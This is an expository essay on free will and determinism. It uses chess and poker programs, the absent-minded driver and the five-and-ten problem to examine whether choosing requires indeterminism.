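In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) asked his audience to imagine a computer-simulated world whose starting conditions and rules determine everything that happens in it. One inhabitant stands between fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It computes that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge. It values fruit and dislikes falling, so it moves right.

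In *Good and Real*, Drescher called this process choice. He said that objecting that no choice occurs because the outcome was already determined is like objecting that a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the total was already determined. The computer still has to do the adding, even though only one total is correct.

The comparison is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks that determinism makes deliberation pointless. The inhabitant avoids the cliff because it worked out what would happen if it moved left. A fatalist in the same world who didn't compare its options, because it reasoned that nothing could change what was going to happen, would do worse on average. But the comparison won't persuade people who think that choosing, unlike adding, requires more than one possible result. They can agree that the inhabitant carries out the computation but deny that this counts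 as choosing.

Drescher's view also led him to a stranger conclusion about the past. The complete state of the universe a billion years ago has the property P if the laws of nature lead from that state to his right hand being up now. In a deterministic world, the state had P if and only if he raises his hand now. Drescher claimed that he has exactly as much choice about whether the state had P as about whether to raise his hand, even though raising it neither changes nor causes the past.

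McCarthy and Hayes's method gives a different answer. If we cut the signals to Drescher's arm and send new ones, the arm goes up while the whole past stays the same, so no choice of signals could affect whether the past state had P. This imagined history breaks the normal rules at the cut, whereas Drescher's obeys the laws of nature throughout but needs a different past.

For most decisions it makes no difference which of these histories we imagine. Drescher's example of an exception is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds \$1,000. A closed box holds \$1 million if a very reliable predictor, who has simulated the player, foresaw that the player would take only the closed box. Otherwise it is empty. With the cut, the contents stay the same whatever the player does, so taking both boxes always gains another \$1,000. On Drescher's reading, if the player took both boxes, the predictor would have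 expected it, so it is better to take only the closed box. He admitted that he had no full theory of what "would be the case if" means here. A chess program would face a similar problem if its opponent had run a copy of it before the game and prepared accordingly. In the running example, nothing on the board depends on such a prediction, so both ways of imagining A give −2.0.

### The same position again, or one like it

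The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He insisted that he meant he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if conditions had been different. But he added that further experiments might confirm his belief.

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, thought that this passage had led readers astray. (This is Christopher Taylor, not the Richard Taylor who criticised the definition of purpose by Rosenblueth and colleagues.) They define a possible world as any complete assignment of matter to points in space and time, a deliberate simplification of modern physics. A sentence with "could" then means that something happens in at least one world within a chosen set $X$:

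$$\Diamond_X\ \exists x\,(x \text{ is Austin} \wedge x \text{ holes the putt})$$

Whether Austin could have holed the putt depends on which worlds belong to $X$. If $X$ includes worlds where he took years of lessons, he could have, even if he is a hopeless golfer. If $X$ includes only worlds exactly like ours until the moment of the putt, and determinism is true, nobody who missed a putt could have holed it, whether a champion who narrowly missed or a beginner who hit the ball into a pond. Taylor and Dennett therefore use worlds that are very similar to ours but not all identical to it. In support, they point to Austin's own mention of further experiments, since nobody can repeat a putt under exactly the same conditions.

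Their main illustration, summarised in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), is a pair of computer programs playing chess against each other. The programs use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a deterministic procedure but show no pattern to anyone who lacks the procedure and its starting value. They can therefore play a long and varied series of games. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, adds that restarting the computer from the same state would produce exactly the same series.

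Suppose one of these programs loses a game it would have saved by castling, a move that takes the king to safety beside a rook. To find out whether it could have castled, a programmer can look at hundreds of similar positions from the rest of the series. Replaying the game from the same starting state wouldn't help, because the program would fail to castle every time. If the program castles in most of the similar positions, it could have castled in the lost game too, and some detail such as an unlucky pseudo-random number explains why it didn't. If it never castles, the programmer should check whether the code for castling works. The failure is equally determined in both cases, but it calls for a repair only when the program never castles.

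Dennett later made the same point about Austin's putt, in a passage that Skeptic Ink quotes. He wrote that an experiment can show that Austin could have done otherwise only if the trials vary, so the variation is not a defect in the experiment.

In the running example, the answer depends heavily on $X$. If only the pseudo-random numbers vary, the program could not have played A, because the scores are too far apart for a tie-break to matter. Suppose instead that it searches for a fixed time and only just finishes looking two moves deep. On a slightly slower computer it would stop after one move and play A, so it could have played A in the sense that it was at risk of blundering. Similar circumstances can also reveal lucky successes, since a beginner who putts with closed eyes will sometimes hole the ball. How often a system succeeds across the set is therefore more informative than whether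 it ever does.

We can use Taylor and Dennett's method to find out how reliable a system is and whether a particular failure was typical of it, but not whether the system chooses. A rock thrown again at almost the same angle will land somewhere else, so it could have landed there the first time. A program that reads its moves from a table will also play differently in a slightly different position. To distinguish the searching program from these, we have to ask why the result varies. Only the searching program's result varies because a comparison of consequences came out differently.

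Critics have a more basic objection to changing the circumstances. A reader of the Philosophical Disquisitions post compared it to claiming that a golfer could have made the shot if the grass had lain at a different angle. The Skeptic Ink piece likewise doubts that most people mean this when they say they could have done otherwise. Incompatibilists think that only identical circumstances matter for free will, and in those a deterministic program always plays B.

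## Whether choosing requires indeterminism

If these critics are right that only identical circumstances count, the chess program could not have played A. Whether this matters depends on what is supposed to require that it could have: explaining the move it made, choosing that move, or somebody being responsible for it.

Explaining a game-playing program's move by its evaluation function and its information doesn't require indeterminism. The explanation depends on how the move changes when the scores or the search change, and a programmer can test that even if the laws of nature are deterministic.

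Incompatibilists can accept all of this. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, they can grant that determinism allows people to make choices in the sense in which a chess-playing computer makes them, and that those choices have effects. They deny that this is enough for free will, which they think requires a "genuine choice", with more than one action that the person is able to perform. Some also deny that it is enough for moral responsibility. If determinism is true, they say, people are responsible for their actions only in the way that a chess computer is responsible for its moves. (The current version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), compares them to a dog or a young child instead.)

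If "choosing" means running a choice process, the program chooses, and everyone can accept that. The dispute is about whether anyone has a genuine choice if determinism is true.

### The argument from the fixed past

The best-known argument that choosing requires indeterminism is the consequence argument, due mainly to the philosophers Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us. So what follows from them, including our present acts, is not up to us either.

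Van Inwagen also gave a formal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Let $H$ describe the complete state of the world before people existed, let $L$ state all the laws of nature, and let $P$ be any truth about what someone does, such as "the driver took the side road". The symbol $\Box$ means "it is logically necessary that", and $N P$ means that $P$ is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is.

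| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box((H \wedge L) \Rightarrow P)$ | Determinism |
| 2 | $\Box(H \Rightarrow (L \Rightarrow P))$ | Another way of writing step 1 |
| 3 | $N(H \Rightarrow (L \Rightarrow P))$ | Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary |
| 4 | $N H$ | Nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 5 | $N(L \Rightarrow P)$ | Steps 3 and 4, by rule Beta |
| 6 | $N L$ | Nobody has a choice about the laws |
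| 7 | $N P$ | Steps 5 and 6, by rule Beta |

Under Rule Beta, $Nq$ follows from $Np$ and $N(p \Rightarrow q)$. In van Inwagen's example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth ends.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. Their counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about whether the coin failed to land heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it. Beta implies that nobody had this choice.

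Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by redefining $N P$ to mean that $P$ is true and nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, $P$ might be false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample, because a person who tosses it might get heads. Other philosophers repaired the argument by treating the past and the laws as a single fact that nobody has a choice about. All these versions still depend on the premise that we have no power over the past or the laws.

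The philosopher David Lewis thought that this premise confuses two kinds of power. He imagined having just put his hand down on his desk in a deterministic world, and claimed that he could have raised it instead. He accepted that if he had, a law of nature would have been broken. On his theory, the break would have come slightly before he raised his hand, and raising it would neither have broken a law nor caused one to be broken. So Lewis accepted that he could do something he would have done only if the laws had been different, but not that he could break a law. His imagined history resembles the cut that McCarthy and Hayes make in a machine's output.

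Lewis's distinction seems to meet the charge that compatibilists must believe in incredible powers.

Incompatibilists can still reply that people have the power to do only what they can do given the actual past and laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a thought that remains natural even though the formal argument fails.

### What to hold fixed

One can turn that thought into a shorter argument:

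1. A person has a genuine choice only if more than one option is possible given the complete past and the laws.
2. If determinism is true, only one option is ever possible given the complete past and the laws.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody has a genuine choice.

The second premise is the definition of determinism, so the dispute is about the first. Its supporters often compare a person choosing to a traveller at a fork, who can take only roads that continue the one she is on. In a deterministic world the road never forks. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, without the metaphor this premise only states what incompatibilists believe and compatibilists deny. Compatibilists can also explain why the future seems open and the past doesn't. Our choices cause later events and never earlier ones, and this would also be true in a deterministic world.

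Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, looks for a reason to give special status to possibility given the complete past and the laws, which he calls "all-in" possibility. Our inability to change the past or the laws isn't a reason to hold them fixed, because a person who acts differently in another possible world doesn't have to change anything there. The past or the laws of that world are different from ours.

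Another idea is that a possibility becomes more real as we hold more of the actual facts fixed. Knowles replies that we could then hold the future fixed as well, and only what actually happens would be possible, whether or not determinism is true.

He does accept a more modest defence. When we ask what people can do, we take their situation into account. The laws of nature alone allow Knowles to run a hundred metres in 9.5 seconds, but that isn't one of his options. So including the whole situation is a reasonable default, and compatibilists need a good reason to leave part of it out. Ignorance of the details isn't a good enough reason, because a person's freedom shouldn't depend on how much physics other people know.

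Knowles argues from how we explain and predict choices. To predict which ice cream a boy, Freddy, will buy, we first list the flavours on the van and then consider his tastes. His tastes help determine which flavour he chooses but don't affect which ones are available to him. Knowles therefore says that a person has alternatives if more than one action is possible given everything outside their will, with their desires, values and aims left open.

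The explanation of move B has the same structure, because the rules determine the options and the scores rank them. Knowles counts mental abilities, such as speed at solving maths problems, as outside the will, so we should hold the program's search depth fixed and leave only its scoring rule unspecified. When the program searches two moves ahead, some scoring rules lead to A and others to B, so both moves are open in his sense.

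He makes a similar point about excuses. "Anyone in my situation would have done the same" is a good excuse if "my situation" means external circumstances. If it also includes the speaker's character, the sentence means only that anyone exactly like the speaker would have done the same, which is not an excuse.

An obvious objection is that in a deterministic world, the laws and the external facts of a thousand years ago already imply what Freddy wants now. Knowles answers that we should hold all the external facts fixed only at the time of the action, and leave out enough of the distant past that the fixed facts don't imply what Freddy wants. An incompatibilist may find this too convenient, but the reason for it is the same as for leaving the gap. A bigger difficulty is deciding where the will ends. Knowles treats hypnosis and some compulsions as external because they interfere with the person's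 true nature, but he admits he has no account of what belongs to that nature.

If people can mean different things by "can", the two sides might not be disagreeing about the same claim. A native speaker of Estonian can speak Finnish in the sense that she could learn it quickly, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter tomorrow. Van Inwagen rejects this way of ending the dispute. He says both sides mean what ordinary speakers mean when they are deciding what to do and believe they are able to take each of their options. If he is right, cases like Freddy at the van should decide the matter, and Freddy's case seems to favour Knowles.

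### Settling what happens

The philosopher Helen Steward makes a stronger claim, that determinism would rule out action of any kind. On her view, to act is to settle something that was not settled until then, and in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.

A compatibilist can answer that "settled" has two meanings. The chess program's move is settled before the search starts in the sense that the position and the code already imply that it will play B. But the program has not yet compared A with B, and it will play B only because of how that comparison comes out, so in a second sense the comparison settles the move. Steward could object that the program merely passes on what earlier events had settled. Her argument then needs the premise that an agent settles something only if the complete past left it open, which is very close to the disputed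 premise about genuine choice.

An earlier paper, *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward 2006), criticised Dennett's attempt to show that determinism does not make everything inevitable. Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. These rules are deterministic, yet they produce patterns whose changes look like behaviour. A "glider" of five cells moves across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Enthusiasts design patterns that dodge or deflect whatever might destroy them. Dennett argued that such patterns avoid harm, that whatever they avoid must be avoidable, and that some things in a deterministic world are therefore not inevitable.

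Steward replied that incompatibilists claimed only that whatever actually happens is inevitable. A collision that a pattern avoided did not happen, so their claim doesn't cover it. To reach a more interesting conclusion, Dennett has to add that the collision could have happened, which he can do by considering slightly different starting positions, as he and Taylor did with the missed putt. But then "inevitable" becomes ambiguous in the same way as "could". What happened was inevitable given the exact starting position, but not given only the approximate one. Dennett doesn't explain why only inevitability given the approximate position should matter to us.

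This is a good criticism of Dennett, but Steward's own account of "could" may help compatibilists more than his did. She denies that we survey similar worlds when we say someone could have acted differently. A driver who thinks "I could have turned left" remembers that no sign forbade it and that nobody was holding a gun to her head. If Austin could have holed his putt, he had an ability at the time that made success likely. A golfer's skill, a short putt and light winds could all exist in a deterministic world.

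Steward draws the opposite conclusion. She takes determinism to mean that there is only ever one physically possible future. Everyday claims about what people could have done imply that there are more, so she counts these claims as evidence against determinism. Her conclusion depends on the word "possible" in the definition, and she notes that some of what she says may not hold for other definitions. If determinism means only that the past and the laws together imply the future, a skilled golfer missing an easy putt is not evidence against it.

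### The case from biology

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues for indeterminism from biology in his book *Free Agents* (2023). According to Publishers Weekly's *Free Agents*, he thinks living things are distinguished by agency, the power to affect the world for reasons of their own. Even microbes have it. Reason's *Did Evolution Give Us Free Will?* explains that a microbe treats the molecules that hit it as information about food or danger, and combines these signals with information about its own state and recent history. This gives the whole organism reasons to approach or retreat.

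According to Mind Matters (2025), Mitchell thinks quantum randomness at the molecular level leaves some "causal slack" in the brain. He doesn't think randomness alone amounts to free will. In a reply to an opponent, he adds that experiments have found the components of nervous systems to be noisy. If our behaviour is nevertheless determined, he argues, something at a higher level must be constraining it.

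Compatibilists can agree with much of this. If a microbe's response depends on what its signals indicate about food, that information helps explain the response, even if every molecule behaves deterministically. Noise doesn't prove indeterminism, since deterministic processes can also produce it. If the higher level produces reliable behaviour by constraining the noise, the control seems to come from the constraint. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes this point against a paper by Mitchell and Henry Potter, and argues that they don't show that an open future would make anyone more responsible.

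Mitchell's evidence also concerns acting for reasons, which differs from choosing. A microbe may approach food without working out what would happen if it stayed away. By McCarthy's test, such a microbe reacts directly to its situation rather than choosing.

### Open at one level, determined at another

List agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires alternatives that are really open, but he denies that deterministic physics would remove them. He argues that when we explain someone's action by their goals and beliefs, we assume that they had several options, evaluated them and chose one on that basis. We usually want to know why they did one thing rather than another, and that question makes no sense if they had no other option.

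In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that our best explanations of human behaviour require real alternatives. He holds that if our best explanations require something, and the rest of science doesn't rule it out, we have provisional grounds for believing that it exists. He concludes that we have such grounds for believing in real alternatives, just as physicists have grounds for believing in fields and forces.

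List uses a toy model to show that physical determinism doesn't rule out such alternatives. The table gives a version with four states. States 1 to 4 are complete physical states, and X, Y and Z are less detailed descriptions of them.

| Physical state now | Physical state next | Description now | Description next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | X | Y |
| 2 | 4 | X | Z |

The physical states are deterministic, since 1 always leads to 3 and 2 always leads to 4. But 1 and 2 both realise the higher-level state X, so X can be followed by either Y (realised by 3) or Z (realised by 4). For a person, X might be wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen, which many different brain states could realise. List concludes that a world can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

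The usual objection is that this openness is only ignorance. On any occasion the system is in state 1 or state 2, and anyone who knew which would know what comes next. List replies that this only repeats that the physical level is deterministic, and that the higher level is indeterministic because X doesn't fix what follows. He also argues that there may be no lowest level to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

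List is right that the openness of X is a fact about the system, not about anybody's knowledge. Someone who knew every detail would still agree that X can lead to either Y or Z. But it is a fact about a class of situations, and the incompatibilist was asking about a particular person on a particular occasion. We could also make almost anything look open by describing it vaguely enough, so List needs a reason to prefer one level of description over others.

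List's reason is that the human sciences use that level. Knowles doubts that they use it in the way List needs. Suppose a thief is deciding which of two shiny pieces of metal he can bend with his teeth. The metal's microscopic structure clearly affects his options, but List's level leaves it out. That level also includes people's tastes and preferences, which we normally use to predict which option they will choose. And if human behaviour were found to be deterministic at this level, psychologists would still have work to do, because they would try to find the laws.

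The chess program raises a similar problem. A description that includes the position, the two scores and the rule for comparing them implies that the program will play B. No alternative is open at that level, even though the explanation is complete. List accepts that determinism at the level of agency would rule out free will, but he points out that a theory of human behaviour can imply which option is rational without implying that the person will choose it. This is a fair point about people, who sometimes act against their own judgement, but it leaves alternatives open only when their reasons don't fully explain what they do.

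### Chance between options

That leads to the opposite argument, that indeterminism would make choices harder to explain. Suppose the program has the same information and scores as before, but they leave open whether it plays A or B, and it plays B. The scores of −2.0 and +0.1 would have been the same if it had played A, so they can't explain why it played B instead. Nothing else about the program explains this either, so it seems to be luck.

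The luck objection is that undetermined actions happen by chance. Compatibilists use it as one half of a dilemma for anyone who thinks that free people must be the first causes of their actions. The other half is that if determinism is true, our actions come from causes outside our control. Either way, this standard for freedom seems impossible to meet.

The philosopher Robert Kane believes that free will requires indeterminism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling it "something of a nuisance" for people who share his view. They want indeterminism only because they want ultimate responsibility, which requires that people be the original source of at least some of their choices. These are the choices that form their character, so Kane doesn't need every ordinary decision to be undetermined.

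In reply to the luck objection, Kane argues that causes don't have to guarantee their effects, so a person's reasons can cause a choice by making it likely. If the program's scores gave B a 90% chance, they would still explain a good deal about why it played B, and it would be wrong to compare the move to a knee jerk. The reply is partly convincing, but the scores would explain much less on the one occasion in ten when the program played A. Even when it played B, they would explain only why B was likely, while in the deterministic program they also explain why A was ruled out.

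The reply also does little to establish ultimate responsibility. If reasons cause choices, even only by making them likely, the choices are not first causes, because the reasons have causes that lead back to events outside the person's control. Some philosophers therefore hold that the person, rather than any event in the person, causes the choice, and that nothing causes the person to do so. Critics find this hard to make sense of, and some add that it would still not give anyone control over an undetermined event.

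List faces the luck objection too, because he thinks that a person's complete psychological state can leave several actions open. He answers that having options is different from being random. A choice is the person's own if the person endorses it, could have chosen something else, and would not have made it without intending to. The intention must also lead to the same choice in the most similar situations.

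In the four-state example, suppose that X includes an intention to bring about Y. State 2 includes this intention but leads to Z. List can still say that the intention controls the result in state 1 if state 2 is too different from state 1 to count among the most similar situations. But the person then has control because the intention reliably produces Y, and the possibility of Z adds nothing to that control.

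### Responsibility

Moral responsibility might require indeterminism even if choosing doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating free will and responsibility as one question, since someone could believe that people have free will in a deterministic world and still think, on other grounds, that nobody is ever morally responsible.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. He imagined a man, Jones, who makes a decision for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, a powerful being called Black is ready to step in if Jones is about to decide differently. Black never has to step in. Jones seems fully responsible, although Black would have stopped him from doing anything else.

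Critics reply that Black has the power to take away Jones's ability to decide otherwise but never uses it, so Jones still has the ability. The example has had more success with compatibilists than with incompatibilists. Those who accept it can still think that determinism threatens responsibility, because it traces every action to causes that the person didn't control. (The same worry arises when a designer has chosen a system's objectives for it.)

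List reports that almost 60% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists dominate work on the traditional problem of free will and determinism, and there is a growing consensus that nobody in a deterministic world could ever do otherwise. Part of the difference may arise because many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a view about responsibility. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt about Jones, and with van Inwagen that determinism leaves nobody a genuine choice, could count as a compatibilist in that sense.

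## Randomness and self-prediction in goal-directed systems

Randomness may be useful to a system that makes choices, even if choosing doesn't require indeterminism. The general rule of selecting the option with the highest expected score doesn't involve randomness, but game programs use random numbers for several purposes. For each purpose, one can ask whether pseudo-random numbers are enough or the source must be truly indeterministic.

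### Ties

If two moves share the highest value, the rule doesn't choose between them. The program can break the tie by playing whichever move comes first in the list, so a tie alone is no reason to use chance. Shannon suggested a random choice because an opponent could otherwise win the same game again and again. A pseudo-random generator prevents this if it starts each game from a new value, such as the time on the computer's clock.

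Suppose the program in the running example has a third move, C, also worth +0.1, and a coin toss selects B over C. The scores explain why the program didn't play A, but not why it played B instead of C. This is a small case of the luck objection, which has little force here because the program has no preference between B and C. If the coin had decided between A and B, half the time the program would have played a move 2.1 pawns worse. That move would have been less the program's own choice, since the program's ranking of the moves would have had no influence on the result.

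Stockfish slightly varies the score it gives to draws. Many lines of play may end in a draw by repetition, and VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181014-1833*, explains that when they all had exactly the same score, the search could get stuck on one of them. His change adds or subtracts 1 whenever the engine scores a draw. He calls this random, but it is deterministic because the engine gets the sign from its count of the positions it has searched. The search now follows different drawing lines at different times. In one position from a computer championship, the new version quickly recognised a loss that the previous version had missed.

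Nicolet (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240706-1543*, rounded evaluations to multiples of 16 to create more ties. Alpha-beta can reject a move that is no better than one it already has, so ties let it skip more positions. He then added a random ±1 to help the search explore.

Random numbers can improve an evaluation. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes experiments by Don Beal and Martin Smith in which a program scored the final positions of its search entirely at random. Searching five moves deep, it won all 100 games against an opponent that made random moves. Beal and Smith also added a random number worth less than a pawn to a count of material. This program scored 63% against one that counted only material, and 97% when the programs also followed captures.

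*Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search* reports their explanation that random scores favour positions with more available moves. The highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so a player with 4 moves can expect a best score of 0.8, and a player with 19 moves can expect 0.95. The random numbers therefore act roughly like the mobility term in Shannon's formula, whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

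### Engines that don't repeat themselves

Some engines give different moves for the same position even when they aren't set to vary their play. Stockfish can divide its search among hundreds of threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Its developers advise using all or nearly all the threads the computer allows. Threads usually share a table of positions already examined. Tiny differences in timing can determine whether a thread finds a useful result there or checks just before another thread stores it.

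In *Parallel search*, an online forum discussion, a programmer asked whether such variation was a bug. The user bob replied that it was normal, and that the number of positions searched can vary, the score can change, and the engine occasionally finds a completely different best move. In another discussion, *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), the user syzygy wrote that no parallel search can be both deterministic and efficient. He considered a search with one thread deterministic, but called this "a kind of fake determinism" because changing the size of the table can change the move.

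"Fake" seems the wrong word, since the same input and settings give the same move. But his example shows that a move can depend on settings unrelated to chess. The variation between parallel runs, like noise in the brain, doesn't prove indeterminism. Evaluation and information still explain the move in each run. The evaluation function is the same, but the threads have computed different things by the time the engine moves.

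### Matching pennies and poker

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Suppose our program wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If it always shows heads, an opponent who notices will show tails and win every round. If it shows heads with probability $q$, its average winnings are $2q - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2q$ against tails. An opponent who knows $q$ will make the program's result the lower of these, so the best it can guarantee is

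$$\max_q\ \min(2q - 1,\ 1 - 2q) = 0$$

which it achieves at $q = 1/2$. At $q = 0.6$ the opponent shows tails every time, and the program loses a fifth of a penny per round.

Game theorists call a plan of this kind a mixed strategy. Randomizing can help the program because the opponent may have worked out how it plays. On any single round, if the opponent's choice is already fixed, tossing a coin gains the program nothing, because the expected score of a mixture is an average of its options' scores and can't be higher than the best of them. To follow the general rule, the program should therefore compare its possible procedures for choosing, including random ones, by how each scores against the opponent's best response.

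*Embedded Agency* points out that, without randomness, a game of rock-paper-scissors between two good predictors would be paradoxical. If both players can predict each other better than chance and use their predictions to win, their predictions can't all be right.

A pseudo-random sequence protects the program as long as the opponent can't work out the next number. The opponent may know the whole procedure if the starting value stays secret. An indeterministic source would add protection only against an opponent who could calculate the future from the state of the world, and a biased one would be worse than a good pseudo-random generator. A program that used an indeterministic coin that came up heads 90% of the time would lose an average of 0.8 pennies per round to an opponent who knew the bias.

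Poker players need to be unpredictable when they bluff. In the earlier poker example, the pot contained 30 chips, including the opponent's bet of 10, and calling cost 10. Suppose every bet is either a bluff, which loses if called, or a strong hand, which wins. If a fraction $q$ of the bets are bluffs, a call earns $30q - 10(1-q)$ chips on average. This is zero at $q = 1/4$, so if a quarter of the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. The caller can likewise make bluffing break even by calling two thirds of the time, because a bluff risks 10 chips to win the 20 already in the pot.

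Poker programs calculate such probabilities for the whole game. Cepheus, presented by University of Alberta researchers in 2015, learned two-player limit hold'em by playing against itself. It repeatedly calculated how much better each alternative action would have done and made the better ones more likely. Its strategy came very close to one that no opponent could beat in the long run. During a game, it only looks up the probabilities for its information set and uses a random number to pick an action.

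Poker players can bluff unpredictably without a random number generator. For example, a player could follow a fixed rule of bluffing only with certain weak hands. The cards are shuffled and the opponent can't see them, so the opponent can't predict when the player will bluff.

McCarthy left mixed strategies, in which a system chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, out of his account of free will. He did say that making the results of actions probabilistic, or even quantum-mechanical, would not change the nature of the account. The same seems true when the choice of action is partly random. A poker program, for example, can compare several strategies deterministically, choose one that bluffs with a certain probability, and then use a random number generator to decide each bet. Its evaluation function and information explain why it bluffs with that probability, and the generator's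 output explains why it bluffed in a particular hand.

### The absent-minded driver

Chance can also help a system that has no opponent but can't remember what it has done. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a hotel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

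Under any fixed plan, he must do the same thing at both exits. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. But suppose he continues with probability $p$ at each exit.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves at the first exit | $1 - p$ | 0 |
| He continues once and leaves at the second | $p(1 - p)$ | 4 |
| He passes both exits | $p^2$ | 1 |

His expected payoff is $4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$. Its slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. He gets home on only two nights in nine, but his average payoff is higher than with the best fixed plan.

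The absent-minded driver needs to be able to act differently at the two exits on the same night. Tossing a coin once in the bar and obeying it at both exits would never get him home, even if the coin were indeterministic. He doesn't need to be unpredictable, because nobody is trying to outguess him.

The driver can do better with an ordinary clock than with independent coin tosses. Suppose the exits are 30 seconds apart, and the second hand is equally likely to be anywhere when he reaches the first one. He continues if the hand is in the first half of the minute and leaves if it is in the second half. Half the time he leaves at the second exit, and otherwise he leaves at the first, so his average payoff is 2. The clock partly replaces his missing memory. If the exits were exactly a minute apart, the second hand would be in the same position at both, so he would never get home.

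The driver can also go wrong by reconsidering his plan on the road. Suppose he has decided always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now is worth half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2, and continuing is worth only 1. But he would reason the same way at the first exit, leave there, and get 0. His calculation assumed that he would continue at the other exit, but it gives him a reason to leave at both. To plan well, he has to take his own reasoning into account.

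### The five-and-ten problem

A chess program tries out moves on an imaginary board without checking whether its own code would ever make them. In effect, it makes McCarthy and Hayes's cut at its own output, treating each move as independent of the code that selects it. A system that is part of the world it reasons about may lack such a clear boundary, and its information about itself can interfere with its comparison of options.

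The general rule uses $P(o \mid a, I)$, the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes option $a$, given information $I$. If $I$ implies that the system won't take $a$, then $a$ has probability zero. Calculating $P(o \mid a, I)$ as an ordinary conditional probability would then require dividing by zero, so the rule gives $a$ no score.

In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* sets out in detail, an option gets a score, but an absurd one. An agent can take \$5 or \$10 and cares only about money. It has the complete code of itself and of its world, which simply pays out whichever amount it takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

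> If I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$.

The system takes 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it will take 5, even though it seems bound to take 10.

One reason is the meaning of "if" in formal logic. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes 5, then "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get a million" are both true.

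This could mislead the agent only if it could use the fact that it takes 5 before deciding to do so. Löb's theorem makes that possible. If $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable, the theorem states that

$$\Box(\Box P \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow \Box P$$

In words, a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ itself. As an article in Inference explains, this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so one might expect the system to be able to prove that statement for every $P$.

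Now let $P$ be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, its code then makes it take 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true because its premise is false.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this by reading its own code.
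5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes 5.

In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader doubts that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. But steps 1 to 3 rely only on the agent's code, which makes it take 5 if it finds such a proof. They don't assume that the agent is good at getting money.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the problem to the rule "if I can prove I will take \$5, then I'll take \$5". By Löb's theorem, an agent with this rule will take \$5. The mistake is easier to see in this version, because a proof that an agent will do something is not a reason for the agent to do it.

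We can still explain the agent's choice by its evaluation and its information. It preferred more money to less, and it had a valid proof of a true statement that gave the \$10 a value of 0. But that value doesn't measure what the agent would have gained by taking the \$10. It came from the fact that the agent wasn't going to take the \$10, whereas the −2.0 for move A in the running example came from the position that A leads to.

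The problem doesn't arise for every agent that searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers agents that look for one proof about each option and then take the option with the higher payoff. (UDT is updateless decision theory, designed for agents whose surroundings may contain copies or predictions of them.) Such an agent goes wrong if it knows enough about the order of its search, for example that it would find a proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" before any proof that gives the \$10 another value. It can't always know this about both options, because it could then also prove that it takes 10, a contradiction.

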